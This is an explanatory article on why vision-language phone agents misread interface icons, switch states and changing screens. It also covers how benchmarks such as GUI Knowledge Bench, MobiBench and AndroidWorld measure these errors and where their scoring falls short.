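# How vision-language models misread phone interfaces: missing interface knowledge and errors about changing screen states

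## How a model reads and operates a phone screen

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can describe actions, such as tapping a certain point or typing a word, which ordinary software can carry out on a device. A phone agent combines a vision-language model with such software to carry out a user's instruction step by step, working mainly from pictures of the screen. Commercial versions exist, including ByteDance's Doubao AI Smartphone (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *VenusBench-Mobile*). Phone agents still take wrong actions, some because of poor aim or planning. Other errors start earlier, when the model misreads what an icon does, whether a switch is on, or what just changed.

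Research on reading phone screens predates the agents that operate them. Around 2020 and 2021, researchers built models that described single elements (Widget Captioning) or summarised whole screens (Screen2Words), usually with help from the app's structural data. *Spotlight* (Li and Li, 2022) used only a screenshot and a marked region. After training on about 2.5 million phone screens and 80 million web pages, it outperformed earlier methods that used both screenshots and structural data.

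### The loop

Phone agents all run the same cycle, which Google's developer guide to its Computer Use tool describes in four steps. The application sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action. The application executes the action, then captures a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

*Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) shows the cycle on an Android emulator, a simulated phone running on a computer. The task was to play a round of the word puzzle Wordle. When the page loaded, a "How to Play" pop-up covered the board, and the model returned a click at x = 884, y = 190. These coordinates run from 0 to 999 across and down the screen, whatever its size, so the script converted them to pixels on the emulator's 1080 by 1920 screen (roughly 955 across and 365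 down), sent Android's tap command and took the next screenshot.

Grounding is finding the place on the screen that matches a described element, such as "the icon that closes the pop-up", usually as coordinates. The close icon is a control, which is any interface element that a user can operate, such as a button, switch, checkbox, slider or date picker. Many controls have a control state, such as on or off, enabled or disabled, or a slider's current value. The close icon is simple to use, since tapping it closes the window, but a switch is harder because a tap reverses its current state. *See, Think, Act*, a 2025 study of such toggles, has the agent perceive the current state, infer the state the user wants, and only then decide whether to tap.

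### Screenshot and accessibility tree

Some agents receive the accessibility tree as a second input. This is the structured list of on-screen elements that the operating system gives to screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind users. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without the tree on 133 tasks in 26 purpose-built iPhone apps. The tree in that study listed each visible interactive element's type, name, label, current value and centre coordinates. For a switch, the current value shows in text whether it is on or off, so the model doesn't have to judge this from the switch's colour.

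Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed 26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 52% with the tree added. One task was to order food and then post a message in another app. With screenshots alone, the model reached the checkout and used the rest of its 50 steps on a small payment-confirmation toggle. With the tree, it finished the whole task in 22 steps. The gap probably overstates the benefit of better reading, because the tree condition also added tools, such as tapping an element by its identifier and opening an app directly. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with the tree, falling from 26% to 16%.

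The tree can also be incomplete or wrong. Li and Li cite measurements of Android view hierarchies, the structural records that earlier screen-reading models used. About 37% of screens contained objects with invalid boundaries, and 92% of floating action buttons (the round button that hovers over many apps) had no text label. Those figures date from 2022 and 2018 and may have improved. Schmid reports that web pages embedded in apps, and games that draw their own graphics, often expose no elements. On the iPhone, Jang and colleagues could extract the tree only through Apple's testing framework, which needs a Mac running Apple's development software. An agent on a customer's own iPhone would therefore have to rely on what is on the screen.

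### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, the small units into which software cuts its input. For text these are words or parts of words. For an image, the service first shrinks the picture if it exceeds a size limit and then divides it into square patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into lists of numbers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small further network compresses each 2 by 2 block of these into a single token and passes it to the language model. Since a patch there is 16 pixels wide, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and *VTCBench* (2025) works out that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens. OpenAI also uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models. For Claude the patch is 28 by 28, and Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the count as

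⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The iPhone captures in iOSWorld measured 1206 by 2622 pixels. At full size, each would use 44 × 94 = 4,136 tokens. Claude models from version 4.7 onward accept up to 4,784 tokens but no side longer than 2,576 pixels, so they shrink the capture by less than 2%. Earlier versions accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels per side, so the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* reduces the same capture to 721 by 1568 pixels, about 60% of its original width. Jang and colleagues reduced every capture to 706 by 1536 pixels to stay under that older limit. An icon 48 pixels wide on the phone was 28 pixels wide in the image the models received, the width of one Claude patch.

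Details near that size can be lost because each token summarises a whole patch. *MedSPOT* (2026) explains that a target smaller than one patch may share the patch with its surroundings or cross a border between patches, so that no token represents it distinctly. The model can then find the right area but not the exact spot.

How much this matters on a phone depends on the model and the settings. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested whether seven recent models could read five-character codes, printed in black on a white label and marked by a thick red ring. The images were 2048 by 1536 pixels, which is about as many pixels in total as an iPhone screenshot. At default settings, the capital-letter height at which a model could read half the codes ranged from 4 to a little over 6 pixels, depending on the model. Hardly any phone text is that small. Small text is therefore a weak explanation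 when a current model misreads a full-size phone screenshot, but a better one when the agent's software has shrunk the image first.

But crisp black letters are an easy case. A switch's on and off states may differ only in tint and in the position of a knob that moves a few pixels. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model missing a colour that was visible in the pixels it received. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small and older model, recognised a region as purple only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eight times per side, which added no new detail but spread the region over many more tokens. *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025) cites studies in which vision-language models often failed to distinguish subtle colour differences, and OpenAI's guide warns of trouble with graphs or text in which colours or line styles vary. None of this evidence comes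 from phone switches, so it suggests how a model might misread one but not how often that happens. The closest practical warning is in Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), which lists checkboxes, dropdown arrows and small toggle switches among the hard targets. Its example comes from a desktop computer, where a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution monitor shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280 by 720 screenshot.

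### The phone's state and the screen

Even a perfect reading of the screenshot would leave things out, and a little notation helps to keep track of them. Let Sₜ be the phone's true state at step t: everything about it that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes application memory, files and the state of the network; *MAPLE* (2026) adds elements that are currently off the screen. Let Oₜ be the screen as captured, which shows part of Sₜ, and let Aₜ be the action. One turn of the loop is then

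Sₜ → Oₜ → Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Oₜ₊₁.

The agent chooses Aₜ based on the instruction, the current capture and any record it keeps of earlier captures and actions. It never has access to Sₜ itself. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes phone tasks this way. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

Hidden state is any fact in Sₜ that affects what happens next but is not visible in Oₜ, such as the contents of the clipboard. Two phones in different states can therefore show identical screens. If the right action differs between them, no agent that sees only the screen can be right every time on both. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent's error by comparison with the best policy available with the same information. It counts an action as a hallucination only if the agent prefers it to the best available action and the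 chosen action's expected result is worse by more than a set margin. Nobody can compute that best policy for a real phone, so the paper uses human experts in its place, who see only what the agent saw.

The arrow from Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁ also simplifies how the screen changes. Jang and colleagues treat this transition as deterministic, which is reasonable in a simulator that starts every task from the same prepared state. The survey treats it as often random, because networks lag and interfaces update late. A real phone also changes without any action from the agent, for instance when a call comes in. The agent captures only still images, so it doesn't see these changes as they happen. After each action, Google's sample code for browsers waits up to five seconds for the page to load, then one more second before taking the next picture. A transient event, a screen change that appears and disappears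 by itself, can begin and end during that wait.

Time also passes while the model computes its answer. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, describe four ways timing can make an action fail. The evidence may disappear before any capture records it, or the agent may decide from an old capture when a newer one exists. A correct decision may become outdated before the tap arrives, or the tap may arrive too late. Model speed alone does not determine which of these occurs.

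### Four ways to get "turn on Bluetooth" wrong

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to turn on Bluetooth while the phone is showing its quick-settings panel. The panel is a grid of small tiles, each with an icon. A tile is coloured when its feature is on and grey when it is off.

A model may not have learned that the angular, B-like symbol means Bluetooth. It could describe the symbol stroke by stroke and still tap the tile for contactless payment instead. Printing the word "Bluetooth" under the icon would help, but a sharper image would not, because the model lacks interface knowledge. This is the information a model has, before seeing a screen, about what controls mean, how they are operated and what operating them does. In *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between locating an element, understanding its function and using it properly,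 and give the example of an agent that clicks a scrollbar instead of dragging it.

A model may also recognise an icon but misread whether the control is on. For example, if Bluetooth is already on but the model mistakes the coloured tile for a grey one, it taps the tile and turns Bluetooth off. This is a state-reading error, a wrong belief about the current condition of a control or screen when the evidence was available to the model. The error can occur even when the tap lands in the centre of the right tile. A printed label doesn't help in this case, but an enlarged crop or the tile's value in the accessibility tree might.

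In a third case, the tile really is off and the tap is correct, but the phone briefly displays a message that Bluetooth could not start. The message is gone by the next screenshot, which looks exactly like the one before. Tapping again is reasonable given that screenshot, but it will fail again. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports a similar failure on the web, where a cache error led to a prompt to refresh the page, but the prompt disappeared and the agent kept clicking "Login". Reading the screenshots more accurately would not help, because none of them contains the message. The agent needs to capture the screen while the message is visible and retain what it showed.

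Finally, the screen may never have shown the fact that decides the outcome. Suppose the user's employer manages the phone and has set a rule that switches Bluetooth off again after a minute, and the panel gives no sign of it. The agent taps the tile, sees it light up and reports success. It has read everything correctly, but the user still ends up without Bluetooth. By contrast, if the Bluetooth switch is just further down a settings page, one swipe reveals it, and an agent that doesn't swipe has failed to look. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) finds that agents often fail in this way, clicking a wrong visible element instead of exploring.

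Tapping the wrong spot is a separate fault, in which the model picks the right tile and reads it correctly but gives coordinates that land on a neighbouring one. Sometimes the surrounding software causes this. Anthropic notes that when the declared image size differs from the real one, every click is off in the same direction. Grounding has become quite accurate on standard tests. *GUI-Lens* (2026), a method that crops the screen in stages, used GPT-5.5 to place its point inside the described element for 98.3% of text targets and 94.8% of icons on phone screens. However, those tests describe the target to the model, so they don't measure whether it would have chosen that element on its own.

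Bad planning is a separate problem. An agent can interpret the panel correctly and still open the Wi-Fi page first, or open the Bluetooth page and report the task as finished without touching the switch.

Published error categories do not match these distinctions exactly. Jin and colleagues group an element's appearance, its function and how one interacts with it, so the unknown icon and the misread switch fall into the same category. Gong and colleagues rate tasks by the perception, understanding, decision, action and memory they demand. Noticing a change on the screen counts as perception, while carrying information from one screen to the next counts as memory, so the vanished Bluetooth message could fall under either. The two papers' shares of "perception errors" can't be compared until someone re-sorts the underlying cases.

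## How errors in reading a screen are measured

Researchers test screen reading in four main ways. They ask a model questions about a screenshot, have it locate or list the elements on one, compare its next action with an action that a person recorded, or let it carry out a whole task on a live phone or emulator. Applied to the Bluetooth tile, the tests look like this:

| Test | What the model must do | What it can detect | What decides the right answer |
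|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a screenshot | Say whether the marked tile is on or off | Missing interface knowledge or a state-reading error, apart from aim and planning | Human labels or logged actions |
| Locating or listing elements | Point to the Bluetooth tile, or list every tile | Poor grounding, and elements the model overlooks or invents | Boxes that people draw or software takes from the accessibility tree |
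| Matching a recorded action | Choose the next action, given the instruction and the screen | A wrong step, whatever its cause | The action a person took when recording the task |
| Completing a whole task | Turn on Bluetooth, starting from the home screen | Whether the user gets the result, including after mistakes | Code that checks the system's state, human judges or a judging model |

Asking a model questions about a screen is the best way to separate misreading from other errors. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws a red box around the element in question, so the model doesn't have to find it. A wrong answer then suggests a gap in knowledge or an error in perception. A right answer doesn't rule out mistakes during a task, because an agent that can read an element when asked may still tap it without checking it first.

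Human labels contain errors too. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports that people who relabelled LVBench, a widely used set of questions about long videos, corrected 20.5% of its answer key. Logged actions avoid that labelling work. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of screen changes built from recordings of people using websites, counts the screenshot that came next as the right answer. But an advert or a slow-loading picture can also change a page, so the researchers inspected the candidate pairs of screenshots and removed those in which the recorded action could not explain the visible difference.

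Tests of whether a model can locate an element on a screen usually count its answer as correct if the point it gives falls inside the element's bounding box. These tests use single screenshots, as *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out, so they can't detect when a model misreads a change between screens. Boxes taken from the accessibility tree also reproduce the tree's errors. If the tree omits a button and a model correctly lists it, a test that asks for the elements on the screen may count the button as invented.

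### Allowing for guessing

A model that knows nothing can still expect to score 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. A chance-corrected score removes this head start. It rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100.

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its score corrected for guessing is (80 − 50) / 50 × 100 = 60 with two options per question and (80 − 25) / 75 × 100 = 73.3 with four. Questions about switches tend to have two possible answers, so raw scores overstate how well models read the screen most on these questions.

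The right value for chance isn't always obvious. The yes-or-no questions in GUI Knowledge Bench have a third option, "unknown". A model that picks evenly among the three would score 33.3%, so a raw score of 80% would be corrected to 70%. If "unknown" is rarely the answer and the model avoids it, guessing scores closer to 50%, and the corrected score is closer to 60%. EvoGUI uses the same formula but measures the chance level by averaging four runs of random choices.

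Models can also beat chance without seeing the picture or video. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, the questions and options from six video benchmarks but withheld the videos. It beat chance on all six by 6 to 28 points and kept about half of its normal accuracy. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question or the picture. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a set of picture questions with ten options, where chance is 10%.

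Wrong options written by a language model seem to make it easier to pick the right answer from the options alone. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, Chandak and colleagues' options-only model scored 39%, against a chance level of 25%. On MMLU-Pro, whose makers used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the options to ten, it scored 41%, against a chance level of 10%. This matters for GUI Knowledge Bench because GPT-5 drafted many of its questions and options. Shi and colleagues discarded questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, could answer without the screenshot, but a stronger model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without it.

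A more direct check is to run the tested model on blank images. Yang, Shi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B. Its accuracy at picking which of two screens came next fell from 70.8% to 49.1%, about the level of guessing, so it had been using the screenshots. Its accuracy at picking the action from three choices fell only from 57.5% to 43.1%, which is still above the 33% expected from guessing. Part of that score came from knowing which actions are common.

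### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side.

OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 83% of the questions about screen states in GUI Knowledge Bench. The published percentages fit a set of 218 questions, which gives a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 218) = 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 88%. GPT-5-Chat's score of 79% falls inside that interval. On a test this size, a four-point gap is weak evidence for choosing one model over the other. The two may still differ in ability, and because both answered the same questions, a closer comparison would count only those on which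 they differed. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many questions.

Correcting a score for chance also widens its margin of error. If every question has two options, a margin of 5 points either way becomes 10 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one screenshot are not, because a model that misunderstands the screen may miss all ten. To compute their intervals, Piercy and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole videos rather than single questions. Intervals of this kind don't account for wrong labels, and adding more questions doesn't correct those labels.

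### Removing the options

Shi and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the multiple-choice format. They gave three models from 2025 the interface questions, which cover what controls do, what layouts mean and what state things are in. In one run they shuffled the options. In another they removed the options, had the models answer in their own words, and used the same three models to judge the answers.

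| Model | Original options | Shuffled options | No options (range across judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.2% | 85.7% | 55.1–57.2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.2% | 85.9% | 52.0–55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 47.0–48.6% |

In the main text, Shi and colleagues write that performance "remains consistent" when the options are shuffled and when they are removed. This is true of shuffling, but their appendix table shows that removing the options lowered each model's score by roughly 30 points. The models' ranking did stay consistent, but with only three models this is weak evidence. o3 and GPT-5-Chat tied with options, and o3's lead of two or three points without them is within sampling error.

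Lucky guesses can't account for a drop this large. If every question had four options and a model picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, a score of 85% would mean that it could answer about 80% of the questions without guessing. With two options per question, that figure would be about 70%, which is still well above the models' score of around 55%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater difficulty of recalling and expressing an answer without a list to choose from. This is plausible, since a person may fail to name an icon's function but recognise it among four descriptions. If this explanation is right, the model has the knowledge but the free-answer test fails to elicit it.

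The options may also help a model by narrowing down what the question is about and letting it eliminate implausible answers. According to *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), asking without options removes several influences at once, including the order of the options and clues in their wording. Shuffling removes only the effect of order, so scores that stay stable after shuffling may still depend on information in the options. In the video study, shuffling changed scores by at most 1.3 points, while removing the options lowered every model's score.

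Strict judging is another possible cause of the drop. The three judges differed by at most 3.5 points on any model, so no single harsh judge caused it, though all three could be equally strict. Piercy and colleagues found that changing the judge moved scores for identical video answers by up to 11.9 points. They also had a separate model, which never saw the video, match each free answer to the nearest option. On EgoSchema, one of their benchmarks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options and 23% or 30% without them, depending on the judge. Matching raised the score to 73.9%, so most of the loss came from how the judges scored the wording. Matching recovered much less on LVBench, where the model scored 84.1% with options, 56% or 64% without them, and 67.7% after matching.

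Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, used as judges, agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with one another if the models receive the correct answer and only have to decide whether a response matches it. Shi and colleagues do not state whether their judges received the correct answer.

Chandak and colleagues add that the question must be specific enough to answer without options, and some of the phone and desktop questions probably weren't. Shi and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5 give, as an example to follow, a question asking which of the following statements is correct, and they allow "none of the other options" as the right answer. Nobody could answer such questions without the list of options. It is unknown how many the test contained, but each would have lowered the free-answer score without revealing anything about the model.

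Piercy and colleagues also tested video agents with a design that would help separate these explanations for phone screens. The agents gathered evidence without seeing the answer options, which were shown only when they had to answer. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, scores came within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice scores, so the options helped the agents choose an answer much more than they helped them find evidence.

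A phone agent doesn't get four descriptions of an icon to choose from, so 85% probably overstates how well it would interpret icons unprompted. But it doesn't have to explain the icon in words that satisfy a judge either. The choice of format should matter less for a switch, because its possible states are obvious without a list.

### Matching a recorded action

Tests against recordings come closer to what an agent does. A person carries out a task while software saves each screenshot and action. Researchers later show the model a saved screenshot and compare its proposed action with the recorded one. Step accuracy is the share of actions that match. These tests are easy to run and repeat because they don't need a running phone, but they count a valid action as wrong if the person chose a different one.

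Some scoring rules count a tap as correct only if it lands at or near the recorded point, although a tap anywhere on a button normally has the same effect. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, rescored five agents on the hard part of AndroidControl, a large collection of recorded Android tasks. They accepted any point inside the target element's box, and success scores rose by 6.9 to 11.5 points. The new coordinate rule may not explain the whole increase, because one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also improved at choosing the right type of action, from 67.3% to 82.9%, and the rule should have barely affected that score.

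Correcting the tasks and labels then added another 3.1 to 6.2 points. In one task, the agent had to look for a venison goulash recipe. The recorded action was typing the text, so tapping the search bar first counted as an error. In another, the search results were already on the screen, and the labeled action was a swipe to the left, which would not have helped.

The corrected scores are probably too high, because Leung and colleagues re-examined only items that three chosen agents had all failed. They therefore left in place any wrong label that had given one of those agents undeserved credit. They also give conflicting estimates of how much of the benchmark is flawed, about 30% in one place and over 70% in another.

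A more general remedy is to accept any of several actions at each step. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) builds on existing recordings of 508 tasks in 66 apps. Two language models generated alternative actions for each screen, and human annotators added missing ones and removed bad ones. Three annotators checked each step and settled the list by majority vote. Each step had 2.95 valid actions on average.

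To see how much this matters, they scored a GPT-4.1 agent in four ways on the same 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs in an Android emulator. Scoring against the single recorded path gave a completion rate of 16.2%, which missed about half of the agent's successes. Allowing several actions per step gave 34.0%, AndroidWorld's own checks of live runs gave 30.6%, and human judges who reviewed the live runs gave 32.3%.

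Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement between MobiBench and human evaluators, but this figure measures how close the two overall success rates are (34.0% and 32.3%), not whether the two methods passed the same tasks. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent's success rate was 47.9% under MobiBench and 17.4% under human evaluation. Lower MobiBench scores on other tasks partly offset this difference.

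The overestimate comes from how the test runs. When the agent picks a valid alternative, the test marks the step correct but then shows the next screen of the original recording and rewrites the agent's history as if it had taken the recorded action. Recordings tend to follow short routes, so the test puts an agent that starts on a long route back on the short one. The test also ends a task at the first wrong action, so it can't measure recovery from mistakes. It is further limited in measuring errors about changing screens, because the agent often sees a screen that its own action did not produce, so the test can't show whether the agent would have noticed that its action failed.

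The success rate on whole tasks can't be calculated from step accuracy alone. GPT-4.1's best configuration in MobiBench chose a valid action on 81% of steps, and the average task has 8.2 steps. If errors were independent and every task were that long, the agent would finish about 18% of tasks. It finished 42.7%, because some tasks are much shorter and because errors cluster in the hard ones.

### Judging whole tasks

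Letting the agent run freely avoids the problem of a fixed path, because the agent may take any route and correct its own mistakes. The task success rate is the share of tasks that end in the required result, as judged by a person or an automated check.

Code can check the phone's internal state, such as whether Bluetooth is on, even if the final screenshot shows something else. But these checks take a lot of work to write. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. An app update can also break a check without anyone noticing.

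A judging model needs much less preparation, since it decides from screenshots. But the final screenshot may not show whether the agent did the task correctly. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 200 tasks, gives the example of an agent told to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. An agent that sorts by price and one that picks a mouse at random can both finish on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse, and a judge that sees only this page will pass both. When the steps matter, *ProBench* therefore also gives the judge a written account of the agent's taps.

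In a human check, the judge was correct on 96.0% of tasks that could be judged from the final screen. On tasks that depended on the steps taken, it was correct on 89.7% when the record of those steps came from the accessibility tree, as in the main experiments, and on 94.1% when a model wrote the record by comparing screenshots. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the highest-scoring agent in the test, at 40.1%. A judge that reads screenshots can misread a switch just as an agent can, and if both are the same model, they may well make the same mistake.

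Scoring code can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents were working on websites, business software and desktop computers, not phones. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task itself was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery.

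The rate of wrong verdicts varied with the checking method. In WorkArena, where code inspects database records, 23 of the 24 failure verdicts were correct, and there wasn't enough evidence to judge the other one. In WebArena, which often compares text answers, five of 23 verdicts were wrong. These differences are only rough estimates because each benchmark had so few runs.

The auditors also disagreed among themselves. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Depending on the model or group, 7.7% to 20.2% of the checkers' verdicts on those 104 runs were judged wrong. Without screenshots, the two models changed their own verdicts on 12 and 13 runs and noticed fewer of the successes that the checkers had missed.

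Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their result can't be used to correct a published success rate. If an agent scored 30% and the checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of the remaining runs, the true rate would be about 37%, but only if every recorded success was real. False successes like the random mouse purchase would lower that figure, and Dong and colleagues did not estimate how common they are. For phones, the nearest evidence is Im and colleagues' comparison, in which AndroidWorld's code and the human judges came within two points of each other overall. Errors in both directions could still have largely cancelled out.

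## Missing and misapplied knowledge of interfaces

When an agent fails to turn on Bluetooth, we can rarely tell from the failed run whether the model knew the Bluetooth symbol. Shi and colleagues built GUI Knowledge Bench to test such knowledge on its own. It has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms: Android, iOS, Windows, macOS, Linux and the web. The screenshots come from existing collections of recorded tasks, new runs of ByteDance's UI-TARS agents, YouTube tutorials and the researchers' own use of desktop computers.

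### What the questions cover

The questions fall into three groups. Interface questions are about what a control does, what state something is in, or what the layout means. On a phone, they might require knowing that three vertical dots open a menu, or that the upper of two city names in a flight app is the departure city. A red box or dot marks the relevant element.

Interaction questions are about actions and their effects. Tapping an app's icon on the home screen opens the app, while a long press opens a small menu. A model might see the home screen before and after that menu appears, and have to choose whether a tap, a long press, typing or scrolling opened it. In other questions, the model gets the action and has to choose the next screen from several options, or gets the type of action and has to identify the details, such as where the finger touched the screen.

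Procedure questions are about whole tasks, such as pairing headphones. A model might have to put "open Settings", "turn on Bluetooth" and "choose the headphones" in order, or judge from a series of screenshots whether the pairing is complete.

The table gives results for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all from 2025. The question counts are inferred from the published percentages.

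| Group | What the model must work out | Questions | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The state of a control or system | 218 | 83.0% | 70.2% | 53.2% |
| Interface | What a control does | 422 | 84.1% | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Interface | What the layout means | 155 | 88.4% | 78.1% | 60.0% |
| Interaction | Which screen follows an action | 580 | 76.6% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
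| Interaction | Which type of action caused a change | 587 | 76.0% | 62.5% | 50.6% |
| Interaction | The details of that action | 577 | 60.3% | 45.8% | 44.5% |
| Procedure | Whether a task is complete | 635 | 67.6% | 63.8% | 17.0% |
| Procedure | The right order of steps | 309 | 95.5% | 94.8% | 48.9% |

The two larger models did best at ordering steps, but this is an easy test of planning because the models are given the steps, which an agent has to come up with itself. Common sense also often settles the order, since a user can't choose the headphones before opening the page that lists them.

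The low scores on action details don't necessarily mean that models lack interface knowledge either. For a tap, the wrong options are points close to the right one, so a model must tell neighbouring positions apart, which is close to grounding. For typed text, the wrong options differ from the right one by a typo, a missing part or changed capitalisation.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 17.0% on task completion, well below the roughly 33% expected from picking at random among yes, no and unknown, which means it systematically favoured wrong answers. Stronger models also misjudged task completion. In one desktop task, the user wanted the Freeform app's icon removed from the Dock, the row of icons on a Mac's screen. A different app had disappeared, yet o3, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged the task complete.

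These results pool all six platforms, so none of them is a score for phones alone. The application list includes WhatsApp and Snapseed as well as desktop programs such as Xcode and DaVinci Resolve, but it doesn't give the number of questions for each. Sorting the questions by platform would also need some care, because GPT-5 supplied platform labels when it drafted questions, and one example in its instructions labels a question about controlling a camera from a phone as Excel on Linux.

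### Do models know controls better than states?

Shi and colleagues conclude that current models identify what controls do but struggle to perceive the state of the system. For o3, the evidence for this is very weak, since its scores on the two kinds of question differ by only 1.1 points. The 95% margin for a difference between two separate sets of questions is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂).

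With 218 state questions and 422 questions about what controls do, the margin of error for o3 is about 6 points either way. The gap was 6.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, each with a margin of about 7, so both are borderline. Some older models had larger gaps, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 14.6 points lower on state questions, with a margin of 8.

Of ten models that Shi and colleagues tested together, nine scored lower on states, and the tenth, GLM-4.5, scored below 50% on both. But the ten results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the 218 state questions happened to be hard, every model's score on them would fall.

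Guessing, on the other hand, may make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that half of the state questions were yes-or-no, and that the other state questions and all the questions about controls had four options. Corrected for chance, o3's scores would be 72.8 for states and 78.8 for controls, and the gap would grow from one point to six. The actual mix of questions may be quite different, but its effect on the scores could easily be larger than the one-point gap.

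The two categories also overlap in the examples in GPT-5's instructions. One of the "state" examples is a question about how the user can get more controls for aligning objects. The answer is to select more than one object, which is knowledge about how the program works. In the instructions for questions about what controls do, one example's correct answer is "The camera is not currently connected to WiFi", which is a fact about state. A model could therefore miss a state question because it doesn't know the program, or miss a question about a control because it misread the screen.

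The benchmark suggests a modest gap for several models and hardly any for the best one. A fairer test would ask about the function and the state of the same controls, with answer options that are equally easy to guess.

### Knowledge applied in the wrong place

A model can also know a convention and apply it where it doesn't hold. Shi and colleagues give the example of an update notification in Apple's Safari browser, which models often mistook for a pop-up that blocked the page. Many apps do use pop-ups that the user must close before doing anything else, and the models' answers fit that convention. But a notice can look similar and still leave the page behind it usable.

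On a phone, the same mistake would lead an agent to take unnecessary steps to close a harmless banner, or to conclude that it can't continue. More general knowledge about interfaces wouldn't help much, because the rule about pop-ups is usually correct. The model needs to check whether this window is an exception. One wrong answer doesn't show whether the model ignored visible signs that the page was still usable or never learned what those signs look like.

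On the interaction questions, models similarly tended to choose a click when the right answer was some other action, on phones as well as desktop computers. A click or tap is a sensible guess when a model is unsure, because it is such a common action, but it would make an agent open an app when it should have pressed and held the icon. The error is partly understandable on desktop computers, where it depends on the program whether single, double and right clicks have the same effect.

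### What happens when the agent gets the knowledge

The most direct way to show that missing knowledge caused a failure is to supply it and run the task again. Shi and colleagues did this with tasks from OSWorld, a desktop computer benchmark, that UI-TARS-1.5-7B never completed in 32 attempts. In one, the agent had to add a note to a presentation slide. It kept inserting comments or text boxes instead of opening the separate notes pane from the View menu. In another, it had to turn comma-separated text into a table but never specified the comma as the separator. Once the researchers supplied the missing facts, the agent completed both tasks.

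Beyond those two selected cases, the researchers added a written plan to every task description in OSWorld. The agent's success rate was 24.8% without a plan, 27.6% with plans written by GPT-4o, 28.2% with plans written by people, and 30.8% with plans written by o3.

If the test used all 369 OSWorld tasks, the gain from o3's plans amounts to about 22 more completed tasks. The cause is less certain, because a plan provides facts about the program but also breaks the task into steps and reminds the agent what comes next. Giving the agent its own plan, or one that listed the steps without the program-specific facts, would have helped to separate these effects. The plans from o3 also worked better than human ones, perhaps because people who know the program leave out details that a small model needs, or because o3 writes in a form that suits the agent better.

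Shi and colleagues go further and argue that interface knowledge is necessary for success. They converted 39 tasks into knowledge questions to compare what a model knew with whether it completed the task. Two of the models failed all 39 tasks, whether or not they had the knowledge. These two models' results show that having the knowledge isn't enough, but they can't support the claim that it is necessary, because a model that never succeeds is consistent with that claim whatever it knows.

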